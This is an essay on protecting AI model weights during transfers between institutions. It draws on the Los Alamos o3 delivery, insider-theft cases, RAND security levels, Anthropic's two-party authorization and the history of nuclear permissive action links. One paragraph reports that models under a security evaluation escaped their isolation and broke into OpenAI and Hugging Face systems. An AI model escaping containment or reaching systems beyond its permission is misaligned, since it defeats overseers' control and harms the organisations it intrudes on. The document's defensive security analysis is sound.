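# Two-person rules and dual-key custody for AI model weights during transfers

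## Moving model weights: what can go wrong and what nuclear custody offers

Two-person rules and dual-key custody guard a dangerous asset so that no single person or institution can use it alone. Armed forces developed them for nuclear weapons. The most capable AI models now raise a similar problem because their weights, the valuable part, are a computer file. Sometimes that file has to pass from the company that trained the model to a government or another institution, and during the transfer one employee could copy it or one official could take it over. Whether nuclear practice helps depends on how such a transfer works, and there is at least one real example.

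### The delivery to Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed security brought locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released to the public the month before, for use on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a long Vox article mostly about how the scientists use the model, describes the delivery in one sentence.

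The official announcements do not describe how the weights were handed over. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would install OpenAI's models on Venado, move the machine to a classified network and share it with the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) added that Microsoft would take part in the deployment, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety. OpenAI also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear security work. These terms cover how people use the model but do not specify who may hold, copy or delete the weights.

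The dates given for Venado's network move do not quite fit together. Keating says Venado joined the secure network in August 2025, after a first period of general scientific work with the model. But *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated 8 May, already described the machine as moving to the classified network, and on 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that the move had happened "earlier this year". The parallel announcement from NNSA (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has the same wording. The order matters for custody because, if the weights went onto Venado before the machine changed networks, the conditions under which the laboratory held them changed a second time without another delivery by briefcase, and from then on nobody without a clearance could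 inspect them.

Much of what a custody specialist would ask about is not public. Neither Keating nor the announcements say whether OpenAI encrypted the files, who held the key if it did, or whether the key travelled with the drives. It is also unknown whether each briefcase held all or only part of a set of weights, whether opening one took two people, whose guards they were, and what will happen to the file when the laboratory stops using o3. Outsiders therefore can't judge the one transfer they know about, though these gaps don't show that the arrangements were poor. A nuclear weapons laboratory has long experience of guarding secrets (Keating saw a tape library holding nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network), and some of the answers may well be classified. More such deliveries are likely, since the laboratory has suggested that its work with OpenAI could serve as a framework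 for more partnerships between government and industry, and when Keating wrote, it planned to open two more supercomputers for AI in the summer of 2026.

### What the briefcases held

An AI model is a very large formula containing numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. The trained weights hold most of what the company paid for, which for a leading model means hundreds of millions of dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file, and access to them as functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

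*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, examines how to protect model weights. In a passage that *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes, the report singles weights out because they combine the results of the computing power, training data and algorithmic work. In some cases, someone who acquires them could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

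The file containing a model's weights is small for something so expensive. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A line running at 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would move those 8 trillion bits in a little over 13 minutes. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the file size and transfer time, while compressing it to half a byte halves them, often with only a small loss of quality.

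A company can slow the theft of model weights by limiting the speed of its outbound connections. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to send, which gives a security team time to notice. But when the company transfers the weights itself, it deliberately bypasses this limit, either by opening a fast channel to the recipient or by writing the file to a drive.

Having the file is not quite enough to use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about a disgruntled employee who copies the weights but has no buyer, but not the concern about the receiving institution, which already has the hardware. Venado alone contains 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-accelerator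 chips.

### Copying and seizure

Copying means making an unauthorised set of the weights while the original stays where it was. Nothing goes missing, so a stock check won't detect the copying, and no one can prove afterwards that every copy is gone. The copier is typically an insider, whose job gives them some authorised access to the weights, keys or machines, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's account.

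Seizure means taking control of the weights, or the machines that run them, by force, order or legal power. The party that loses control tends to know at once and may know who is responsible, but knowing doesn't help much if the seizer is a government acting under its own law or the company's chief executive.

Secret copying and seizure also call for different remedies. Watching people closely and giving fewer of them access makes secret copying harder, but does little to stop an official who arrives with a warrant. Withholding something the official needs, such as a decryption key, helps against seizure but not against an employee who already has the file in readable form.

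A successful copy is also permanent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, explain that a company cannot take back weights it has published, because anyone who has stored the model locally still has it even if hosting sites remove it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what downloaders can then do out of the developer's sight, including modifying the model, hosting it themselves and passing it on. Both works describe weights that a company released on purpose, but the same would be true of stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves could remove the safeguards without facing the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

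### The steps of a transfer

A careful transfer begins with export. A model in service is split across many machines, and an engineer gathers the pieces into a set of files on a staging server or drive. The weights are readable at this point, and the engineer or the storage system's administrators could copy them. A government could seize them with a legal order to the company, and the company's own leaders could order an export that its rules forbid.

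Encryption scrambles a file using a data key, a short secret that is typically 256 bits long, and only someone with the key can recover the original. There are roughly 10^77 possible keys of that length, far too many to guess. A thief who copies a terabyte of encrypted weights without the key gets nothing usable, so the secret to guard is 32 bytes long instead of a terabyte. But the key is much easier to copy than the weights, because it can be written out as 64 characters on a slip of paper. Whoever generates the key could keep a copy, and so could whoever administers the machine that generates it. An official who can compel either of them to hand over the key could then decrypt every copy of the weights within reach.

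Then the file travels, by courier or over a network. A courier or guard left alone with a drive could copy it, and robbers or border officials could take it. If the drive holds only encrypted weights and the key travels by another route, copying or taking the drive doesn't give anyone the model. Encryption adds very little if the key is in the same briefcase. All the publicly known security measures at Los Alamos (the locks, metal cases and armed escort) apply to this step, which encryption can make one of the easier ones to protect.

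When the drive arrives, staff at the destination check that it holds the right file. They compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the value the sender gave them separately. A match rules out damage and tampering, but it can't show whether someone copied the file on the way. The staff who log and store the drive could also copy the file, still encrypted, and the receiving institution could seize the drive by refusing to return it.

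The sender can stop the transfer by withholding the key, but it loses control once the weights are decrypted on the recipient's machine. The machine's administrators could then copy them, as could anyone who saw the key and can reach an encrypted copy. Whoever commands the site could seize them without further help from the company.

Loading puts the weights into the memory of the processors that will run the model, often with another copy on local disks so that the system can restart quickly. System administrators, maintenance contractors and the people who run the backups could then copy the weights, unless special hardware blocks their access to the running model. The host can also seize the model without taking the file, by keeping the model running for purposes the sender never agreed to.

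The last step is deletion at the source, if the transfer was meant to move the weights rather than share them. Someone has to erase the original, the staging copy, the backups, the courier's drives and any spare copies of the key. An administrator could secretly keep one of these, and no test can establish that nobody did. A court or government could also stop the deletion by ordering the company to preserve its copy. In the Los Alamos case, OpenAI kept offering o3 to its customers, so it was never going to delete the original. No public source describes what happened to the copies made for the transfer.

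### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and the best-known insider cases to reach the courts since then involve material other than weights.

In August 2026 a federal judge overturned the economic espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, but let stand his conviction for stealing AI trade secrets (ChinaTechNews, *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Federal prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer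 Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The allegations are still unproven and concern overheard conversations. In both cases, the accused worked for the company.

People who received model weights from developers have leaked them, though not those of the most capable models of their day. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had been giving to approved researchers, appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. The Mistral case is probably the closest precedent for a transfer going wrong, because the weights leaked from the receiving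 end.

A model could also copy its own weights out of a company's computers, a risk with no counterpart in nuclear custody. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists this as one of three ways weights could get out, along with theft by an outsider or insider and publication by the company. According to a technical report by OpenAI, in July 2026 models undergoing a security evaluation got around their isolation and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to The Record, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. A two-person rule offers limited protection against software that can steal both people's passwords.

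The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that security is good. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet about it. Bengio and colleagues judge that current protection varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to securing weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues also note that private companies lack access to the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, which is a point in favour of transfers to governments. A weapons laboratory may protect weights from foreign spies better than the company that trained the model, but once the weights are there, the company can't easily object to what is done with them.

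### What nuclear custody offers

Nuclear custodians have guarded for decades against insiders acting alone and host countries that might seize a weapon. Three of their practices recur in discussions of how to protect AI.

A two-person rule forbids anyone from accessing or acting on an asset unless a second authorised person takes part. In the software version, called two-party authorization, one person requests access and another must approve it.

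A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code, so a person can have the weapon without being able to use it.

A dual-key arrangement requires the consent of two governments or institutions before anyone can use a shared asset. The usual example is NATO's nuclear sharing, in which European allies host American bombs.

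Supporters of a two-person rule for weights think the most likely culprit is a single insider, and that requiring a second person at each step is the cheapest way to stop one. Others would let the recipient hold the weights but lock them so that they are unusable until both institutions consent. A third group would use cryptography to require shared consent, splitting the data key among several keyholders so that a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt the file. Sceptics doubt that any kind of custody can work for weights, because people can copy them perfectly as soon as they are in readable form.

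The two-person rule is the best established of these safeguards in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had adopted two-party authorization for access to its weights. Split keys have less direct support, but cryptographers have long used them to protect other secrets, and applying them to weights that pass between two institutions is largely an extension of that work. Anyone who wants to argue for coded locks and dual keys in a transfer of weights has to draw most of the case from nuclear practice. The sceptics can cite Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, who told Keating that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas with AI "everybody knows what's going on". They can also draw on published arguments about why weights can't be recalled once they are out, though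 those arguments mostly concern open release and theft, not a guarded handover.

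## The case for a two-person rule

A two-person rule for model weights would prevent anyone from being alone with a readable copy or moving one without someone else's agreement. Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history of the practice written at Sandia National Laboratories, divides any such rule into three elements: the threat to the asset, the design of the safeguard, and the reliability of the people who operate it. Reliability is the hardest of these for AI companies, which can't screen their staff the way a nuclear force can.

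### One person acting alone

Some employees need access to the weights, which makes them targets for foreign governments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes states trying to recruit insiders at American AI companies and to place remote workers there under stolen identities. It says that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. Leading developers have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, outside the data centre.

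Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employees can reach the weights and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent. If a theft takes two people, at least two of the 100 must decide to steal in the same year, and the chance of that is under 0.5 percent, even before counting the difficulty of finding each other and arranging to be on duty together. Cutting the number of people with access to 20 lowers the two figures to about 2 percent and 0.02 percent, so a company gains most by both limiting access and requiring two people. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that employees act independently, since one person can bribe or threaten another, and robbers have emptied vaults by targeting both keyholders.

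A two-person rule also suits model weights better than it suits most secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. A two-person rule can't prevent such a conversation, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, so a thief has to use a machine to take them, and a second person can see this or refuse to allow it.

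### How nuclear crews do it

The US Air Force designates areas around nuclear weapons as no-lone zones, which nobody may enter without another authorised person. Pedersen lists five criteria that both people must meet, drawn from Air Force instructions that go back to at least 1993. Each person must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the task, be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly, have completed the safety training, and be assigned to that job. Pedersen regards the detection requirement as a major development, because a navy report from 1979 didn't include it.

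Minuteman missile launch centres have much of the two-person rule built into their equipment. When a launch order arrives, both officers compare its code with the one in a sealed envelope, called an authenticator, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. To launch, they must turn two keys at the same moment in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must also verify the order and turn its own keys, so a launch takes four people.

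Loading weights onto a computer is more like maintaining a nuclear weapon than launching one. Two technicians working on an open warhead have no pair of keys that forces them to act together, so the safeguard depends on each understanding what the other is doing. Likewise, if one person at a terminal types commands that the other can't understand, the second person adds very little protection.

An unqualified second person can add risk. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed an airliner in 2015, Europe's aviation regulator had a member of the cabin crew sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out. Critics objected that this created more risks than it removed. Pedersen suggests this was presumably because it put people with no flight training beside the controls. In late 2016 the regulator proposed leaving the decision to individual airlines, and German carriers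 had dropped the practice by 2017. For weights, the equivalent mistake would be to give an unqualified second employee a login just to satisfy the two-person rule.

The armed forces also run reliability programmes that screen people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons for mental and emotional stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that people working in pairs swap roles so that they don't grow complacent. None of this guarantees honesty, and Pedersen notes that somebody has to vet the people who do the vetting. A two-person rule makes this problem less worrying, because a mistake in vetting one person is no longer enough to give that person control of the asset.

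### Two-person rules for secrets that can be copied

Unlike nuclear weapons, which are hard to carry off, model weights can be stolen by copying, so the better precedents involve information. The closest involves cryptographic keys, the lists and tapes of settings that armed forces used to scramble their messages. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling them to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He photographed the key lists and put them back, so an inventory would not have shown a loss. After retiring in 1976, he kept getting keys from Jerry Whitworth, another navy communications specialist he had recruited. The FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985.

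Accounts of the American military's "two-person integrity" rule usually cite the Walker case as the reason it is strictly applied to top-secret keys, although two-person control of nuclear launch codes is older. The rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the material. Containers have two combination locks, equipment holding keys has two locking devices and a physical barrier, and nobody may have both combinations. The rule would have made Walker's method much harder, since it depended on time alone with the lists, but not impossible, since he did persuade a colleague to spy.

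In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, gave journalists a large collection of classified files. That month Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that the NSA was preparing a two-person rule for system administrators. In July Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, compared the rule to the handling of nuclear weapons. He said that nobody touches a nuclear weapon alone, and that the two people who do so have the same specialty, so each can follow what the other is doing.

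Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general reported on how the NSA had carried out seven of its reforms. The agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it had not consistently locked the server racks inside them, and it lacked guidance on managing the keys. It had not fully deployed the technology for overseeing privileged users. It also had not effectively reduced the number of those users, or of its data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move data on and off classified systems with removable media. The agency could not show how many privileged users it had started with, because it had counted them in a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had.

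The audit is probably the best evidence on what happens when an organisation applies nuclear procedures to data. The NSA had money, cleared staff and a recent humiliation to motivate it, yet it still did the visible work of putting two people at the door better than the dull work of locking racks and keeping an accurate list of names. A company or laboratory that announces a two-person rule for weights deserves the same scrutiny. In August 2016, the month of the report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken material home over about two decades. Prosecutors put the seized digital material, not all of it classified, at about 50 terabytes, many times the size of the trillion-parameter model described earlier.

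Computer scientists have designed stricter two-person rules than the one the NSA used. Pedersen describes a system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators each make the same change on separate clones of a machine, and the change takes effect only if the results match. The researchers asked test users to plant a back door of their choice. Everyone chose a different kind or a different hiding place, so the system caught them all. Two administrators who agreed on a back door in advance would still get it through. Even so, the second administrator has to do much more than click "approve". Two people handling weights could do something similar if each independently worked out what the file should be and where it should go.

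### What AI developers have adopted

In *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. An employee would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought that even small laboratories could manage it. It also suggested that governments require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from, which would give an agency receiving weights a way to require the sender to follow the rule.

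Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the version of the two-person rule that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections in Anthropic's safety policy. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and obtain another person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An outsider who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else to authorize the request.

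This is looser than a no-lone zone. The approver approves a colleague's access, but the published description doesn't require the approver to watch what the colleague then does. The colleague could get access by giving a persuasive reason for a legitimate job, and carry out an illegitimate one in the same session.

The ASL-3 standard of May 2025 also left out the most dangerous insiders. It covered "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people with neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised. Anyone who can make a request through the two-party system is therefore a sophisticated insider, so the control applies to people whom Anthropic did not commit to stopping. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections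 against more sophisticated insiders. The gap is serious for transfers because the engineer who exports the weights falls within it.

RAND places the rule on a scale of five Security Levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL2 doesn't address insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system protected only to that level. SL3 introduces multiparty authorization, together with an insider threat programme and software that lets people use the weights without easily copying them. SL4 adds meticulous logging of physical access and occasional tests of employees' integrity. Only SL5 requires supervised access for everyone, the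 nearest equivalent of a no-lone zone, and in 2024 RAND judged that level unachievable.

On this scale, requiring a colleague's permission protects against a disgruntled employee, while constant supervision is for weights that a major power badly wants. A frontier model on its way to a weapons laboratory could easily be such a target. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that the number of people with access be cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

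The most detailed rules so far are in a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out what a company would need to start building now to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. Contributors included security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributing did not imply endorsement. The draft adapts a US government catalogue of security controls and recommends one of them, "dual authorization", especially for operations on protected models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people in any operation on weights must be a custodian from the highest of five staff sensitivity levels.

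Thiergart and colleagues also require two authorised people to be present in the secure zones at all times. Only the custodians may enter unescorted, and a custodian must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers. Candidates for every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the higher levels also require interviews with the candidates and their referees. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months. The draft concedes that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need government help. It gives this as a reason for dual authorization, because a company that can't be sure of any one employee shouldn't depend on a single person.

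The draft's approach to moving weights relies on "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave sits in a single building, and no network may connect one directly to another. Hardware caps how fast data can leave, and any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". Thiergart and colleagues don't specify those safeguards, including who carries the drives, whether two people must stay with them, and who counts the copies. The general rule on dual authorization presumably covers the decision to make the transfer, but a courier transporting an encrypted drive alone would not obviously break any specific provision.

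The draft also assumes that one organisation controls both ends of the transfer. The company designates the custodians, and its chief security officer can certify its own buildings. A government laboratory has no particular reason to accept those custodians or that certification, and the company may have little say over whom the laboratory appoints.

### The cloud provider's staff

A two-person rule inside an AI company doesn't restrict outsiders who can reach the same machines. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, raised this objection there when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models, as Amazon and Google already did. He argued that a senior executive at any of the three companies could order a team to extract the weights, and that the team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. All three companies also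 have AI businesses that might profit from the weights. Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely, and estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of them would consider it worth the risk within a year, but Anthropic's policy had promised protection against corporate espionage teams.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including those of cloud providers. This fits the ASL-3 report, which requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections and approval for access to deployed models. According to Habryka, Clinton pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in a later message. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the scenario lay outside the policy and doubted that executives would approve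 such a theft. He added that more people had authorised access to the weights at Anthropic than at its partners.

These replies address whether Anthropic kept to its policy more than whether a technician at a cloud provider could take the weights. The exclusion shows little about security because it means only that the company had not promised to stop such a person. A commenter in the same discussion gave a better answer, saying that Amazon's Nitro servers have no mechanism for any Amazon employee to reach customers' data, a claim that outside testers had examined and supported. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. The commenter's claim, if true, would make a second person at the rack unnecessary, since a technician working alone could not reach the data. But if Habryka is right, both members of the pair need to be where the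 machines are, and one of them should not work for the host.

The same reasoning applies when a government receives weights. Once the model is on the laboratory's computers, the laboratory's administrators are in the same position as the cloud provider's staff, and an approval system run from the company's head office no longer restrains them.

### The rule at each step of a transfer

A two-person rule is least expensive and disruptive during a transfer to another institution, when the company gives up most of its other protection. Such transfers happen only occasionally and occupy a handful of people for a few days. Expense and annoyance are the usual complaints about two-person rules, and AI researchers who use weights every day could fairly make them, as biologists loudly have. As Pedersen recounts, American biosecurity advisers repeatedly declined to make the rule compulsory in laboratories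 that handle dangerous pathogens, and a Defense Department task force heard that it was onerous, costly and bad for morale because it treated everyone as a suspect. In 2009, however, a researcher left a high-security Canadian laboratory with 22 vials, and its managers learned of it almost four months later, when American border officers found the vials.

Casino managers often have a cashier count the money alongside somebody from an unrelated organisation, such as a member of the state gaming commission. This helps because two colleagues who report to the same manager can both receive the same improper order. The same reasoning suggests that a transfer should, wherever possible, pair one person from each institution, with one acting and the other checking. No published standard sets out such a scheme, but the nuclear criteria and the SL5 draft point towards something like the following.

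| Step | Who acts | Who checks | What the checker must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Company engineer | Company custodian from another department | Right model and version; hash of the readable file; number of copies written |
| Encryption | Company engineer | The same custodian | Hash of the encrypted file; where the key is; that no readable copy remains on the staging machine |
| Transport | Company courier | Recipient's courier | Number of drives; seals; named destination and receiver |
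| Receipt | Recipient's custodian | Company representative | Seals and drive count; hash of the encrypted file |
| Decryption and loading | Recipient's administrator | Company engineer with the necessary clearance | Identity of the machine and its network; hash of the readable file; number of copies on disks and in backups |
| Deletion | Company engineer | Recipient's representative or an outside inspector | Every listed drive, backup and spare key |

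During export and encryption, both people work for the company, because the recipient has no right to the readable weights yet. They should at least answer to different managers. Once the drives are sealed, each pair can include one person from the company and one from the recipient. Neither courier should have the key, in case the two conspire.

The checker should compute the hash on a separate device rather than read it off the other person's screen, since that person could make the screen show a false result. The pair also needs to hash both the unencrypted weights and the encrypted file. On arrival, the recipient can check only the encrypted file and must decrypt it before checking the weights.

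To verify the destination at loading, the checker has to confirm which machine will hold the weights, which network it belongs to and who administers it. A machine can later change networks with the weights still on it, as Venado may have done, so a sound rule would treat such a move as a new transfer and require both institutions to approve it.

The number of copies is the hardest thing to verify, because copying a drive changes neither its weight nor the file's hash. Stolen gold, by contrast, can be detected by weighing. In 1855 a British railway company weighed a consignment of gold in London, bank officials weighed it again in Boulogne, and the discrepancy exposed a theft on the way. With model weights, the checker has to prevent extra copies while the work is going on. The checker needs to know what is plugged into the machine, see that unused ports and network links are disabled, count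 drives in and out of the room, and have logs that the person at the keyboard can't edit. As under the nuclear rule, the checker must be able to detect a wrong act, which requires someone who could have done the export alone.

Loading raises a further difficulty because the model stays on the machine for months. The OpenAI researchers with clearances who advise Los Alamos would be natural checkers during loading, though no public source says that they have this role. They could not watch the computer all year, so every later login that can reach the weights would also need approval from someone outside the laboratory. Otherwise, once the researchers leave, the laboratory would again be enforcing its own rule on its own staff.

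To verify deletion, an inspector works from the list of copies that the pairs have maintained since export. The inspector can watch the company destroy every drive on the list and confirm that the backups and spare keys are gone too. The inspector would miss any drive that was never listed, so this last check depends on how carefully two people counted the copies on the first day.

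## The case for coded locks and dual keys between governments

A two-person rule stops restraining the host once the other institution's people have left. The United States faced a similar problem in Europe around 1960, when allied air forces kept American nuclear bombs attached to their aircraft. It left the bombs there and ordered locks for them, with codes that the Americans would keep. That history is the best evidence that one party can hold an asset and still be unable to use it without the owner's consent.

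### One soldier with a rifle

The United States began moving nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954. American law required it to keep custody of them, but NATO's war plans relied on allied forces to deliver many of them. A Soviet attack might have left no time to hand the weapons over, so allied squadrons kept a few aircraft on Quick Reaction Alert, with the bombs loaded and the pilots ready to take off within minutes.

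In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected NATO installations. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, travelled with them as a consultant. In a 2005 interview with the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he recalled seeing armed aircraft on the runway, with "one soldier with a rifle" to guard the weapons. Agnew asked the guard, who was eighteen or nineteen, what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes. Agnew thought the arrangement was obviously ridiculous.

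In a better-known version, the guard says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead. *Greetings from Los Alamos*, an Arms Control Wonk blog post from a conference, reports that Agnew told this story there too, though the 2005 interview doesn't include that line. The advice makes some sense because a damaged bomb probably won't work properly, and a squadron has other pilots.

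Agnew wrote a report proposing an electronic lock inside each weapon, and Los Alamos sent it to Washington in January 1961. Don Cotter, a Sandia engineer who had worked on the bomb, had a demonstration model built for the committee. The wrong lights came on in rehearsal, so the two men, without telling anyone, reordered their script to match.

Agnew claimed the idea as his own. But according to the committee's statement, it had asked Agnew and another consultant, John Foster, to look into such locks in 1960, and simple combination locks were already being tested in some weapons in Europe by 1959. The motive is clearer. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops among the people the locks should stop, but identifies allies as the original reason for them.

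### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy took up the problem early. The *NSAM List*, an index of his national security action memoranda, includes one from April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. A year later, his administration decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May 1962 at which officials explained the decision to senior members of Congress. Five weeks after the meeting, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons that NATO commands in Europe held or would receive.

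The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the order and the advice behind it, a memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner thought a lock could serve any of four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
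4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He judged that existing safeguards already gave some protection against a deranged individual. He thought protection against seizure would remain incomplete until engineers developed a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available locks to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. People now tend to make stronger claims for the locks, but his is the relevant one for a host that might be tempted to misuse what it holds.

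Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would have finished in June 1963. The largest also covered the weapons of American forces, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. Locking American weapons too guarded against American officers as well as allied ones, and presumably made the locks less insulting to the allies.

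The armed forces disliked the locks. Agnew told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that they objected that the locks implied distrust and that the code might not arrive. He answered that they were not supposed to act without the code, and asked how waiting for a code differed from waiting for an order. The second objection is stronger than he allowed, because a short spoken order can get through when a more complicated system has failed. The congressional committee supported the locks but worried about fitting them to every weapon system before anyone had experience using them.

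One air force general, John D. Stevenson, favored the locks. He told Agnew that they would let him spread his weapons across many bases without worrying that somebody would use them, whereas without locks he had to keep them shut away. Stevenson's argument may also be the best one for locking model weights. A company or government that can't control what a recipient does with a model will either refuse to share it or share it and hope the recipient doesn't misuse it, so a working lock would let it share more.

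Wiesner answered the worry that codes might be missing when needed by leaving open who would hold them. A high headquarters could keep the code, or the American officer guarding the weapon could have it. Giving it to the officer would keep him as ready to use the weapon as before, but no better protected against allied troops willing to threaten him. The lock therefore guards against the host country only if the code is kept out of the host's reach.

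Installing the coded locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), took far longer than the order suggested. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) had to raise the programme's priority in March of that year. In 1974, during fighting between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the American defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. As late as 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks. There is also a dispute over whether the air force set the codes for missiles in the United States to eight zeros. Anyone relying on a lock to protect model weights should ask when it was installed and who checked it.

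### How a permissive action link works

A typical PAL has an electric switch, driven by a small motor, in the arming signal's path. Loeber (2002) explains in *Building the Bombs*, a history of the American weapons plants published by Sandia, that the switch blocks the signal until someone enters the right code from a controller on the ground or in the aircraft. The switch then closes and the weapon can be armed in the usual way, but the crew still needs a separate order to use it.

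The laboratories improved the locks in stages, which the public record divides roughly as follows.

| Type | Code length | Possible codes | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 3 digits, later more | 1,000 upwards | A combination lock blocking a socket, a circuit or a panel; later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | 4 digits | 10,000 | An electromechanical switch for missiles, worked from a portable device |
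| Category B | 4 digits | 10,000 | Control from the cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or set a new code; later models limited wrong tries |
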